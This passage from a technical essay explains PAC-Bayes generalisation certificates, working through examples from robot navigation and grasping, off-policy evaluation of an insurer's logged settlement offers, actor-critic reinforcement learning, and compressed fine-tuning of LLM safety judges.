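Majumdar and colleagues choose the posterior that minimises the square-root bound, so the complexity term discourages overfitting during training. The insurer, by contrast, computed a certificate only after training its model.

The first experiment simulates a ground vehicle driving at a fixed speed among 20 to 40 cylindrical obstacles. The vehicle measures distances along 20 rays and steers away from nearby obstacles. Two parameters determine how sharply it turns. The designers chose 50 combinations of these parameters, each defining one policy, and gave the 50 policies equal prior weights.

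With only 50 policies, the learner can simulate every policy in every environment. For 1,000 environments this takes 50,000 simulations of about a hundredth of a second each, or roughly eight minutes on one processor. The average cost of any posterior is then a weighted average of 50 known numbers. For a fixed penalty size, the learner minimises this average subject to a limit on the KL divergence. This is a relative entropy program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve without getting stuck in a local minimum. The learner repeats the calculation for 100 penalty sizes and keeps the best result.

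| Training environments | Certified collision-free rate | Rate measured in 100,000 new environments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

The certificates hold with 99% confidence. They are good even for small samples because the complexity term for a posterior over 50 equally weighted policies can't exceed ln 50, or 3.9 nats. For 1,000 environments, the term ln(2√n/δ) is larger, at 8.8 nats. Using a hundred times as many environments raised the certificate by eight points but left actual driving performance almost unchanged.

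For neural networks, the posterior is a Gaussian over the weights, and the learner minimises the bound by gradient descent. A cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at a collision has zero gradient almost everywhere, so the learner trains on a smooth substitute, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The average cost over the Gaussian has no formula, so each training step estimates it from one random draw of the weights.

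After training, the learner returns to the original cost and estimates r(Q) from many policies sampled from the posterior. It adds a margin because the sample is finite, then inverts the tighter kl form of the bound.

Majumdar and colleagues first tried this on the same vehicle with ten adjustable steering parameters and 100 training environments. The certified success rate was 77.6%, and the measured rate was 92.5%. The vehicle drove slightly better than it had with the 50 fixed policies, but the guarantee was weaker.

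A network trained on depth images of 2,000 simulated objects chose where a robot arm should grip an object. The certificate guaranteed a success rate of at least 70.6%, and the policy succeeded on 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the complexity term succeeded on 78.0%.

Part of the gap between 70.6% and 82.0% comes from estimating r(Q) with only 1,000 draws from the posterior. If the policy failed on 18% of the training objects, as it did on the new ones, the margin for this estimate alone would be 5.0 points. With the 30,000 draws used for the vehicle, it would be 0.9 points. Majumdar and colleagues also expected more draws to improve the certificate, though they would require more computation.

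The last experiment used a small drone and 100 steering policies. Training in 1,000 simulated environments gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, and the real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on new obstacle courses. This agrees with the certificate but is weak evidence for it, because a drone with a true success rate of 75% would do at least as well about 9% of the time. The certificate applies only to environments like the simulated ones. The hardware trials tested whether the simulator was realistic enough, but only partly, because the depth sensor was still simulated, with readings supplied by a motion-capture system.

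### Priors from split data, demonstrations and synthetic environments

The priors in these experiments were simple. The steering prior gave every policy equal weight, and the grasping prior favoured grips near the object's centre. Majumdar and colleagues thought better priors were a promising way to improve the certificates, and Majumdar's group at Princeton tried three sources of them in 2020 and 2021.

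Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, trained the prior on a separate part of the data. Their drone's network takes a depth image and selects one of 25 short manoeuvres, called motion primitives. They trained a Gaussian over the network's weights on one set of environments, then drew a finite list of networks from it and gave each the same prior probability. They used the other environments to find the best posterior over the list by convex optimisation. The complexity term therefore depends on the length of the list, not on the number of weights in each network.

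*Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020) built the prior from human demonstrations. A person specified 300 successful mug grips in a simulator, which took about an hour. A network learned to reproduce this range of grips, with ten random numbers determining which grip it used on a given mug. Ren and colleagues then froze the network and adjusted only the distribution of the ten numbers, using 500 new training environments. The prior gripped mugs all along the rim and succeeded 83.3% of the time. The posterior gripped them at a fairly fixed position and succeeded 98.4% of the time, with a certificate of 93.0%.

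The 500 environments were less varied than their number suggests. Ren and colleagues divided 50 mug shapes between demonstrations, training and testing, then randomly rescaled each shape to make many mugs. The certificate therefore strictly covers only new rescalings of the training shapes. The 98.4% comes from shapes the robot had not trained on, so it is evidence of wider generalisation than the certificate guarantees.

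Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning by Combining Generative Models and Real-World Data*, generated 50 sets of 50 synthetic environments, trained one policy on each set, and gave the 50 policies equal prior weights. In the mug task, the synthetic objects were hollow cylinders, and although a generator this crude can weaken the certificate, the certificate remains valid.

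This approach leaves the whole sample available for the bound, which helps most when data are scarce. With 980 drone environments, it certified 79.1%, compared with 70.2% for Veer and Majumdar's method. The certificates generally improved as the synthetic environments became more crowded, with strong results at 30 obstacles, even though the target environments had 23 each.

| Task | Source of the prior | Certified | Measured in simulation | Successes on hardware |
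|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight | Split data | 78.5% | 81.6% | – |
| Four-legged robot on rough ground | Split data | 79.3% | 82.2% | – |
| Mug grasping | Demonstrations | 93.0% | 98.4% | 74 of 75 |
| Box pushing, easy | Demonstrations | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39 of 45 |
| Box pushing, hard | Demonstrations | 79.1% | 86.4% | 36 of 45 |
| Indoor navigation | Demonstrations | 74.1% | 79.9% | – |
| Drone flight | Synthetic environments | 83.2% | 86.1% | – |
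| Mug grasping | Synthetic environments | 94.6% | – | 29 of 30 |

The figures for drone flight and the four-legged robot measure average progress, not the share of attempts completed. A drone that always crashed four-fifths of the way through a course would score 80% without ever finishing one. The box-pushing cost also gives partial credit in simulation, depending on how far the box ends up from its target.

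In the easy box-pushing task, the real arm's success rate was 86.7%, slightly below the certified 88.8%. With only 45 attempts, the gap could easily be due to chance. But Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences between the simulated and real arms contributed, and the certificate doesn't cover either of these.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

The 2026 review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* describes PAC-Bayes bounds as both certificates and training objectives for robots, but the examples it cites date from 2021 to 2023. Newer work has developed the two uses in different ways.

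Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, certify controllers for systems with known dynamics and random disturbances. Here, a context is a whole sequence of disturbances. They use a single-draw bound, so the certificate covers one controller drawn from the posterior and kept. Every controller in their class is stable by design, meaning disturbances of limited total size can't make the system's motion grow without limit. The certificate therefore only has to cover the controller's cost, which they rescale to lie between 0 and a fixed maximum.

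Splitting the data into two parts can tighten the bound without changing the controller. The first part produces a Gibbs posterior, which serves as a better prior for the second part. If λ is divided between the two stages in proportion to the amount of data in each, the final posterior is exactly the one that a single stage would have produced.

In a simple simulated system with one state variable, they drew ten controllers for each combination of sample size, prior and confidence level. Every measured cost was below its bound. These controllers have only two parameters, so they could compute the average over the prior on a grid. For larger controllers they estimate this average by random sampling, and their correction for sampling error can be very large. With costs between 0 and 1, eight disturbance sequences, δ = 0.2 and their recommended λ, the correction is still about seven percentage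 points after a billion draws from the prior. It grows rapidly with the number of sequences, because the recommended λ increases and the correction depends on e^λ.

*PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the bound only to improve training. It trains diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a sequence of robot actions by removing the noise step by step. The training objective has the form of a PAC-Bayes bound, but the KL divergence is multiplied by a factor between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁵, a divergence of a million nats counts as only ten. The loss also measures how well the network predicts the noise, not whether the robot completes its task, and the robot uses the posterior's average weights, which the general theorem doesn't cover. The objective therefore doesn't certify the robot's success rate, and the paper reports no such certificate.

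Training with weight noise and a KL penalty gave mixed results. With 140 training demonstrations, the success rate on a difficult simulated tool-hanging task rose from 40.1% to 73.8%. Weight noise without the penalty achieved 54.4%, so the penalty accounts for more than half of the gain. On an object-transport task, however, the success rate fell from 76.1% to 70.1%, even though the network predicted noise more accurately. A real arm succeeded in all 200 attempts, but these were ten repetitions of each of 20 planned movements, so they are much weaker evidence about new situations than 200 independent trials would be.

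Designers can also get a guarantee for a finished robot policy by testing it directly. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) computes confidence intervals for a policy's average performance from trials in independently sampled real environments. The interval needs no complexity term because the policy is fixed before the trials. Using real trials also avoids assuming that a simulator matches the world.

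## When the data depend on the policy's own actions

A robot designer with a simulator can try every policy in every training environment, but an organisation that learns from its own records sees only what followed the actions it took. Long runs of actions add a further difficulty, because each step depends on the steps before it. PAC-Bayes bounds can cover both cases, but they need extra assumptions about how the data arose.

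### Reweighting logged decisions

Suppose the insurer makes a settlement offer on each claim, either by phone or by letter. The reward is 1 if the claimant accepts and 0 otherwise. The current system, called the logging policy, chooses at random. It phones 10% of claimants with small claims and 90% of those with large ones. Its log of 10,000 offers looks like this:

| | Calls | Accepted | Letters | Accepted |
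|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 small claims | 500 | 200 | 4,500 | 1,350 |
| 5,000 large claims | 4,500 | 3,600 | 500 | 150 |

Claimants accepted 53% of all offers and 76% of those made by phone, so the insurer is considering phoning everyone. The 76% overstates how well that would work, because nine out of ten calls concerned large claims. Phoning succeeded with 80% of large claims but only 40% of small ones. About half of all claims are large, so phoning everyone should succeed about 60% of the time.

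Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) gets this answer without sorting the claims into groups, which would be impossible if every claim were different. IPS multiplies each logged reward by the weight π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) and averages the results. Here π(a|x) and π₀(a|x) are the probabilities that the new policy and the logging policy, respectively, take action a in context x. If the new policy phones everyone, an accepted call has weight 1/0.1 = 10 on a small claim and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 on a large one, and letters have weight 0. The estimate is (200 × 10 + 3,600 × 1.11)/10,000 = 60%.

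The method works because the logging probabilities cancel. In a context x where action a has expected reward r(x,a), the average weighted reward is

Σₐ π₀(a|x) · r(x,a) · π(a|x)/π₀(a|x) = Σₐ π(a|x) · r(x,a),

which is the expected reward of the new policy. The logging policy must give some probability to every action that the new policy might take.

Small logging probabilities make the estimate unstable. In the insurer's log, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if the insurer had phoned 10,000 claimants. If the logging policy had phoned only one small claimant in a thousand, the log would contain about five such calls. Each accepted call would count 1,000 times and raise the estimate by ten points. The standard error would be 14 points.

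### Clipping and smoothing the weights

Large weights can also push losses outside the range from 0 to 1, which most of the bounds require. In *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, London and Sandler (2018) replace any logging probability below a threshold τ with τ, so no weight exceeds 1/τ. Multiplying the weighted rewards by τ then brings them into that range.

Clipping can only reduce the weights, and the rewards are never negative, so the clipped estimate is too low on average. A certified lower bound on the clipped reward is therefore also a valid lower bound on the true reward.

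*Exponential Smoothing for Off-Policy Learning* (Aouali, Brunel and colleagues, 2023) shows that the bias can still mislead a learner. Its example has 100 actions, with success rates falling steadily from 10% for the first to 0.1% for the last. The logging policy takes action 50 in 95% of cases and divides the rest equally among the other actions. Action 50 succeeds 5.1% of the time. The correct weight for each of the other actions is 1,980. With 50,000 records and weights capped at 100, the best action appears to succeed only 0.5% of the time, so a learner would go back to action 50. Without the cap, the estimate for the best action is right on average, but it is based on about 25 trials and has a standard error of about six percentage points.

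Aouali and colleagues instead divide by π₀(a|x) raised to a power α between 0 and 1. This shrinks large weights gradually and keeps their order, whereas clipping treats all probabilities below τ alike. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) replaces each weighted reward wr with (1/λ)·ln(1 + λwr). For small λ, this barely changes ordinary weights but greatly reduces extreme ones.

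The table gives the average estimate for phoning everyone, with its standard error. The true success rate is 60%.

| Method | Logging policy phones 1 small claimant in 10 | Logging policy phones 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 60.0% ± 1.4 | 60.0% ± 14.1 |
| Clipping, τ = 0.2 | 50.0% ± 0.8 | 40.1% ± 0.5 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.8 | 51.8% ± 1.0 | 44.2% ± 3.6 |
| Logarithmic smoothing, λ = 0.02 | 57.8% ± 1.3 | 42.6% ± 2.2 |

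No method recovers much about small claims from five calls. The biased estimates stay low, which is the safe direction for an insurer deciding whether to change its policy.

The logarithm also allows a very short proof. Let V be the expected reward of a policy fixed in advance and V̂ its smoothed estimate from n records. Exponentiating undoes the logarithm, so exp(nλV̂) is the product of the n terms 1 + λwr. Each term has mean 1 + λV, and the records are independent, so the product has mean (1 + λV)ⁿ, which is at most exp(nλV). Markov's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

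V ≥ V̂ − ln(1/δ)/(λn).

The proof needs no upper limit on the weights. With λ = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.5 points, and the insurer can certify that phoning everyone succeeds at least 56.3% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to weighted rewards between 0 and 10, gives a lower bound of only 47.8%.

### The logging policy as prior

The 56.3% holds only if the insurer decided to phone everyone before looking at the log. To cover a policy chosen from the log, London and Sandler treat a randomised policy as a mixture of decision rules, each assigning one fixed action to each context. The probability of an action is the probability that a rule drawn from the mixture selects it. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2023) proved in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* that any policy can be written as such a mixture.

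The insurer's logging policy is a mixture of three rules: phone everyone (probability 0.1), phone only large claimants (probability 0.8), and phone nobody (probability 0.1). The insurer therefore phones 10% of small claimants and 90% of large ones, as required.

This mixture can serve as the prior, because the insurer fixed it before the log existed. The posterior is the mixture that defines the new policy, and KL(Q‖P) measures how far it has moved from the logging policy. Sakhi and colleagues' 2024 bound then has the same form as before. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q at once,

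V(Q) ≥ V̂(Q) − ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / (λn),

where V̂(Q) averages the smoothed estimates of the individual rules. This average smooths only the logging probabilities, because the change-of-measure argument needs an estimate that is linear in the policy. That requirement also rules out capping the whole ratio π/π₀, which is why London and Sandler clip its denominator.

The policy of phoning everyone has a prior weight of 0.1, so its complexity term is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The margin grows to 2.6 points and the certificate is 55.1%. The certificate exceeds the logging policy's 53% by 2.1 points, a difference that Sakhi and colleagues call the guaranteed improvement. They recommend deploying a new policy only if this difference is positive, and otherwise collecting more data. Because the 53% is also an estimate, we subtract 1.2 points for its possible error, using Hoeffding's inequality, which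 leaves a guaranteed improvement of 0.9 points at 90% confidence.

For policies with many parameters, London and Sandler use a Gaussian prior centred on the logging policy's parameters, so the penalty grows with the squared distance from those parameters. In their experiments, this worked better than the usual penalty on distance from zero whenever the logging policy was better than random choice. But their bound is loose. In the insurer's example it certifies at most about 37%, whatever τ is, because its margin allows for every record having the largest possible weight.

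### Guaranteed improvement in experiments

Experiments on larger problems show the same weakness. Sakhi and colleagues (2023) converted four collections of labelled images and video into simulated logs. The logging policy guesses a label for each item, and the log records only whether the guess was right. London and Sandler's bound never certified an improvement over the logging policy. A new bound that accounts for the variance of the weights always certified one, provided that one half is first subtracted from each reward to reduce that variance.

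The 2024 paper tested logarithmic smoothing on 200 simulated logs. On average, the bound guaranteed 26.3% of the possible improvement from the logging policy to a perfect one. The learned policies achieved 36.8%. Sakhi and colleagues report that the guarantee was substantially better than those from clipping, exponential smoothing and an earlier method called implicit exploration, although the policies learned with implicit exploration performed about as well.

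A separate test involved choosing among four policies, including the logging policy. Choosing by ordinary IPS sometimes selected a policy worse than the logging policy, while choosing by the lower bound from logarithmic smoothing never did in 110 trials.

An insurer would deploy the new policy, collect more data under it and train again on everything. The later data then depend on what the learner found in the earlier data. *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) extends the bound to this case. For each batch of records, the bound uses the logging probabilities of the policy that collected it, and n becomes the total number of records. Because each policy is fixed before its own batch arrives, the product in the proof still has a controlled mean at every stage. Ville's inequality, a stronger version of Markov's, makes the guarantee hold after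 every batch simultaneously.

### What the insurer can check in its log

In all these experiments the researchers knew the logging probabilities exactly. A company knows them only if its system randomised its choices and stored the probabilities. It can partly check them by averaging the weights, including those of failed offers. If the probabilities are right, the average should be close to 1 for any new policy. For the policy of phoning everyone, the average is (500 × 10 + 4,500 × 1.11)/10,000 ≈ 1.

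If the logging policy never takes an action, the average weight falls below 1. The certificate still holds if rewards can't be negative, because the estimate counts that action's reward as zero.

Hidden reasons for an action are harder to detect. Suppose staff sometimes overrode the system and phoned claimants who sounded ready to settle. Calls would then look more effective than they are, and the average weight might still be close to 1 if staff made as many calls overall as the system would have. The only way to rule this out is to know how the company made its decisions.

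### Dependence between the steps of a run

A walking robot's position at one step depends on its position and action at the step before. Reinforcement learning usually models this as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The goal is a high discounted return, which is the sum of the rewards in a run, with the reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ. The discount factor γ is below 1.

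In 2011, Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári derived a PAC-Bayes bound for evaluating policies in this setting. They first bound the Bellman error, the difference between the return predicted from one state and the reward received plus the discounted prediction from the next state, and then convert this into a bound on the error in the return. Zitouni and colleagues explain that the conversion makes the amount of data required grow like 1/(1 − γ)⁴, where γ is the discount factor. At the common value γ = 0.99, this factor is 100 million and the bound is vacuous.

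Zitouni and colleagues bound the return directly, which reduces the factor to 1/(1 − γ), or 100. A change at step h of one run can alter the average return over T runs by at most γ^(h−1)·R_max/T, where R_max is the largest reward for one step. Adding up the squares of these limits over all steps and runs gives about R_max²/(T(1 − γ²)). If the steps were independent, a standard inequality would turn this sum into a margin. For dependent steps, a version by Daniel Paulin multiplies the sum by a factor m based on the mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting state hardly affects the distribution of the current one. The change-of-measure argument does the rest. For long runs, with probability at least 1 − δ,

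V(Q) ≥ V̂(Q) − R_max √( m·(KL(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)) / (T(1 − γ²)) ).

So T runs give the precision that T/m runs would if m were 1, and m is at least 4 by the theorem's definition.

In their experiments, Zitouni and colleagues collect batches of 100 runs, each 500 steps long, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. If all 100 runs are used to compute the bound and the complexity term is 10 nats, the margin is about 5% of the largest possible return when m = 4, 25% when m = 100 and 80% when m = 1,000.

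If the runs start independently, each run can instead count as a single context, as in the robot experiments. The ordinary square-root bound then applies without a mixing time and gives a margin of about 28%. In this example, the mixing-time bound is better only if m is below about 120.

### PB-SAC

Zitouni and colleagues use their bound to train policies with an algorithm called PB-SAC. It extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts the resulting return. PB-SAC adds a Gaussian posterior around the actor's weights. While exploring, it often draws several actors from this posterior and follows the one whose action has the highest predicted return.

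Every 20,000 steps, PB-SAC collects fresh runs, estimates the mixing time and adjusts the posterior to improve the bound. It then holds the actor fixed while the critic adapts. Without this pause, performance drops after each adjustment. The prior also moves gradually towards the posterior. This is valid if each new prior is fixed before the runs used to evaluate it are collected, for the same reason as with split data.

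The tests used four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d), each trained for a million steps. Zitouni and colleagues' plots show that PB-SAC's measured returns were competitive with SAC's and that its certified returns rose as the policies improved. On HalfCheetah, the certificates became informative within 100,000 steps. However, a million steps include 50 updates, and each certificate has a failure probability of up to δ = 10%, so several of the 50 could be wrong unless the analyst divides δ among them.

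The mixing time is the hardest assumption to verify. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly rewards and some features of the state stop being correlated over time, and keep the largest estimate so far. They acknowledge that too low an estimate makes the certificate overconfident. The theorem also uses the mixing time from the worst starting state, and runs that never reached that state contain no information about it. For example, a robot that can't get up after falling on its back may seem to recover quickly in every run where it stays upright. Karagulyan and Alquier's *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) uses a different measure of dependence, but according to Zitouni and colleagues, estimating it from data currently requires a finite number of states or a specific model of the process.

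The weights raise another doubt. PB-SAC collects runs with the actor at the centre of the posterior and reweights them to evaluate other actors. Each run's weight is the product of probability ratios over all its steps, so changing one late action can change how much the whole run counts. The proof bounds the effect of that change by the discounted reward from that step onwards, a bound that seems justified only if the weights stay very close to 1.

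The implementation also rescales the weights relative to one another. London and Sandler exclude such self-normalised weights from their proof, because the resulting estimate is no longer a sum of independent terms. Zitouni and colleagues argue that rescaling is conservative, like clipping, but a rescaled weight can be larger than the original one. I would therefore treat PB-SAC's certified returns as estimates.

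### Freezing the policy and running fresh episodes

*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* separates training from certification. It uses REDQ, an actor-critic method, to train policies for the same four robots and a humanoid, and then freezes the policies. Each frozen policy runs for 100 new episodes to provide data for the certificate, and for another 100 to test the certificate.

The certificate bounds the average squared error of a second network, which predicts the discounted return from the robot's current state. It does not bound the return itself. A robot that always falls over immediately might have a very low error bound because its return is easy to predict.

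The table compares a prior trained on half the data with the recursive method described earlier, using six parts. The figures are averages over five fully trained policies for each robot, and errors are normalised by the largest observed return.

| Robot | Certified error, split-data prior | Measured error | Certified error, six-part recursion | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
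| Ant | 0.060 | 0.045 | 0.074 | 0.041 |
| Hopper | 0.117 | 0.064 | 0.116 | 0.054 |
| Walker2d | 0.076 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.046 |
| Humanoid | 0.206 | 0.085 | 0.244 | 0.089 |

For these fully trained policies, the simpler split-data prior gives tighter bounds than deeper recursion in 20 of 25 cases, although the paper describes deeper recursion as generally giving the tightest bounds.

All the measured errors were below their certified limits, but the sample size in the bound is questionable. The data points are individual states, not episodes. To reduce the dependence between states, the method keeps only every third or fifth one and treats those as independent. With γ = 0.99, the returns from two states five steps apart still share about 95% of their expected value if rewards are steady. A 1,000-step episode would contribute 200 such states, so 100 episodes would count as 20,000 independent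 contexts.

Fresh episodes can also directly certify the return of a policy fixed in advance. If 100 episodes average 80% of the largest possible return, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees an expected return of at least 67.8% at 95% confidence. This requires only that the episodes be independent and start under the same conditions as future ones. In a simulator, the designer can ensure independence by resetting everything between episodes. On a physical robot, heat and wear can carry over from one episode to the next. The designer can look for a trend in the scores but can't rule out every such effect.

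## Certifying a safety judge by its agreement with labels

A safety judge is a language model that reads a prompt and another model's response and labels the pair safe or unsafe. Companies use these judges to screen outputs that people don't have time to read. The judge's task closely resembles the insurer's. Each pair is a context, and human annotators take the place of the assessor. The judge's verdict on one pair doesn't affect which pair comes next, so the ordinary bounds apply as long as the sampled pairs are independent.

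Lamb and colleagues take an existing judge, fine-tune it on labelled pairs, and count the bits needed to describe the change. They train and certify the judge on the whole sample, whereas a held-out test would require keeping part of it out of training.

### Shrinking the update

Lamb and colleagues use base models from two families already trained to recognise unsafe content, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They freeze all the weights of the base model and train only a small addition, so the frozen weights add no bits to the description.

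The standard method for training such an addition is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A layer of the model multiplies its input by a d × k matrix W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, one d × r and the other r × k, where the rank r can be as small as 1. Even then, a Llama model with 8 billion weights needs about 3 million trainable parameters, according to *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026).

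*LoRA-XS* (2024) makes the update much smaller. It finds the r directions in which W acts most strongly, freezes them, and trains only an r × r matrix R that recombines them. With r = 2, it trains four numbers per matrix, whatever the matrix's size. On a set of commonsense tests with one 8-billion-weight model, LoRA-XS did better than LoRA while training about 0.4% as many numbers.

Morris and colleagues' TinyLoRA replaces R with a sum v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and fixed, so training only has to find the u numbers v₁ to v_u, and the decoder can regenerate the matrices from a seed. The seven matrices that TinyLoRA adapts in each layer can also share these numbers. If they do, and u = 1, a model with 32 layers has only 32 trained numbers.

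Lamb and colleagues next round each trained number to 2 or 4 bits. At 2 bits, a number can only be −s, 0 or s, where s is a scale factor that takes 16 bits to store. If each of the 32 layers in Llama Guard 3 8B has its own scale, the trained numbers take 32 × 2 = 64 bits and the scales take 32 × 16 = 512, or 576 in total. Their own variant, LoRA-GT, uses a single scale for all the layers, so the total falls to 64 + 16 = 80 bits. The drawback is that layers that changed little must share a scale with layers that changed a lot.

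The last step is lossless compression with Brotli, a general-purpose program. It cut one large LoRA update from 5.6 million bits to 2.0 million. Very small files can grow when compressed, so the code keeps whichever version is shorter and uses one bit to record the choice.

### A certificate from 80 bits

Suppose the 80-bit judge is certified on 792 labelled pairs, the size of the smallest benchmark, with δ = 0.05. The Elias delta code for the file's length adds 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 bits, so the full description takes 91 bits, or 63.1 nats.

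Lamb and colleagues use a generalised Catoni bound that holds for every λ at once and so matches the kl form, with ln((2 + √(2n))/δ) in place of ln(2√n/δ). For 792 pairs this term is 6.7 nats, so the right-hand side of the bound is (63.1 + 6.7)/792 = 0.0881. If the judge makes no mistakes on the sample, its certified error is

1 − e^(−0.0881) = 8.4%.

The table repeats the calculation for other updates to Llama Guard 3 8B to show why the size of the update matters so much. It assumes 2-bit rounding and no errors on the sample, and leaves out compression.

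| Update | Trained numbers | Bits | Certified error, 792 pairs | Certified error, 300,567 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | about 3 million | about 6 million | over 99% | over 99% |
| LoRA-XS, rank 2 | 896 | 5,376 | 99.1% | 1.2% |
| TinyLoRA, one number per matrix | 224 | 4,032 | 97.1% | 0.9% |
| TinyLoRA, one number per layer | 32 | 576 | 40.9% | 0.1% |
| LoRA-GT, one number per layer | 32 | 80 | 8.4% | 0.02% |

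The 80 bits don't include the random seed, the compression flag or the few bits that record which configuration the analyst chose. If these added 16 bits, the 8.4% would rise to 9.7%.

Real judges also make mistakes on the sample. An 80-bit judge that errs on 18% of the 792 pairs has a certified error of 37.2%. A base model with no fine-tuning, whose bound has no complexity term, could err on 33% of the same pairs and have the same certified error. So with a sample this small, fine-tuning lowers the certified error only if it removes a large share of the base model's errors.

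### Results on four benchmarks

Lamb and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion weights) and three of Qwen3Guard (0.6, 4 and 8 billion). Egida contains attempts to trick models into unsafe answers, and the answers themselves. OpenAI Moderation contains only user prompts. For Aegis 2.0, the judge considers both the prompt and the response, while for BeaverTails it decides only whether the response is harmful.

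In all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss (error rate or Brier risk), LoRA-GT gave the tightest certificate and ordinary LoRA gave a vacuous one. The table gives the range of error rates across the five models.

| Benchmark | Labelled examples | LoRA-GT, certified error | LoRA-GT, test error | LoRA, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
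| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, the certificates are within about two percentage points of the measured error. The size of the base model made little difference for Qwen3Guard: the smallest model had a certified error of 17.4% and the largest 16.9%. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) had already found that ordinary LoRA updates were too large to give non-vacuous bounds on the error rate. It obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models by combining LoRA with a further random compression.

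The small updates reduce accuracy. On BeaverTails, LoRA-GT's test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher than LoRA's. On the other three benchmarks the gap ranged from 2.8 to 16.4 points, though Lamb and colleagues call the loss modest in many settings. The gap was largest for Llama Guard 3 1B on Aegis, where test error was 11.8% with LoRA and 28.2% with LoRA-GT. The comparison slightly favours LoRA, because the table uses LoRA's most accurate configuration and LoRA-GT's best-certified one. A company that cared only about catching unsafe outputs would probably deploy the LoRA judge, which has no useful certificate.

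Most of this loss was present before rounding, so it comes from training so few numbers. Morris and colleagues found something similar when training a model on school mathematics problems. With 13 trained numbers, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, but supervised fine-tuning, the method used for the judges, raised it only to 83%. They suggest that supervised training wastes capacity on irrelevant details of the example solutions. That explanation may apply less to judges, which learn to give a one-word verdict.

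On the small benchmarks, the Brier certificates are weaker than they look. A judge that gave every pair a 50% chance of being unsafe would have a Brier risk of 0.25. All five LoRA-GT certificates on Egida are above that, at 0.307 to 0.337, although the measured risks were 0.118 to 0.141. The certificates on BeaverTails are clearly below it, at 0.129 to 0.160.

### How independent the BeaverTails examples are

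The BeaverTails certificates depend on 300,567 examples being independent draws, which they are not. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the full dataset's 333,963 labels cover only 99,734 different prompt–response pairs, built from 16,851 prompts. On average, more than three annotators labelled each pair, and each label is a separate row.

A cautious analyst could treat each prompt as one context. For an 80-bit judge that errs on 16% of the sample, this would raise the certified error from 16.8% to about 19.6%. The certificate would still be informative, but its margin above the sample error would be more than four times as wide.

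Disagreement among the repeated labels also limits how closely any judge can match them. Annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels. If that is the chance that two annotators give the same pair the same label, even the best possible judge would disagree with at least 10% of the labels. LoRA's error of about 14% may therefore be close to the minimum, and much of what the certificate counts as error may be disagreement among annotators.

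### When coarser rounding stops helping

Rounding to fewer bits shortens the description but changes the judge's behaviour. Whether this improves the certificate depends on the sample size n, because the bound divides the reduction in description length (in nats) by n but does not divide any increase in the error rate.

For a 32-layer judge with one trained number per layer, storing each number in 2 bits instead of 4 saves 64 bits. If the 4-bit version is wrong on 15% of the sample, the 2-bit version gets a better certificate as long as rounding raises that error by less than about 5.2 percentage points with 792 examples, or about 0.2 points with 300,567.

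Lamb and colleagues' results follow this pattern. On average, 2 bits gave the best error certificates on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and 4 bits gave the best on the two larger benchmarks. Rounding 60 LoRA-GT updates to 2 bits raised the risk on the sample by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 0.4 points for 4 bits.

The choice of scale matters most at 2 bits. The smallest s that keeps every number within the permitted range rounds any number less than a third as large as the biggest one to zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore try smaller scales, which preserve more of the small numbers but reduce the largest ones. Without this search, 2-bit rounding would have raised the risk by 12.5 points instead of 6.5.

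### When the base model has already seen the sample

As in the insurer's case, the certificate is invalid if the base model was trained on the certification pairs, because the 80 bits describe only the changes made to the model after that training.

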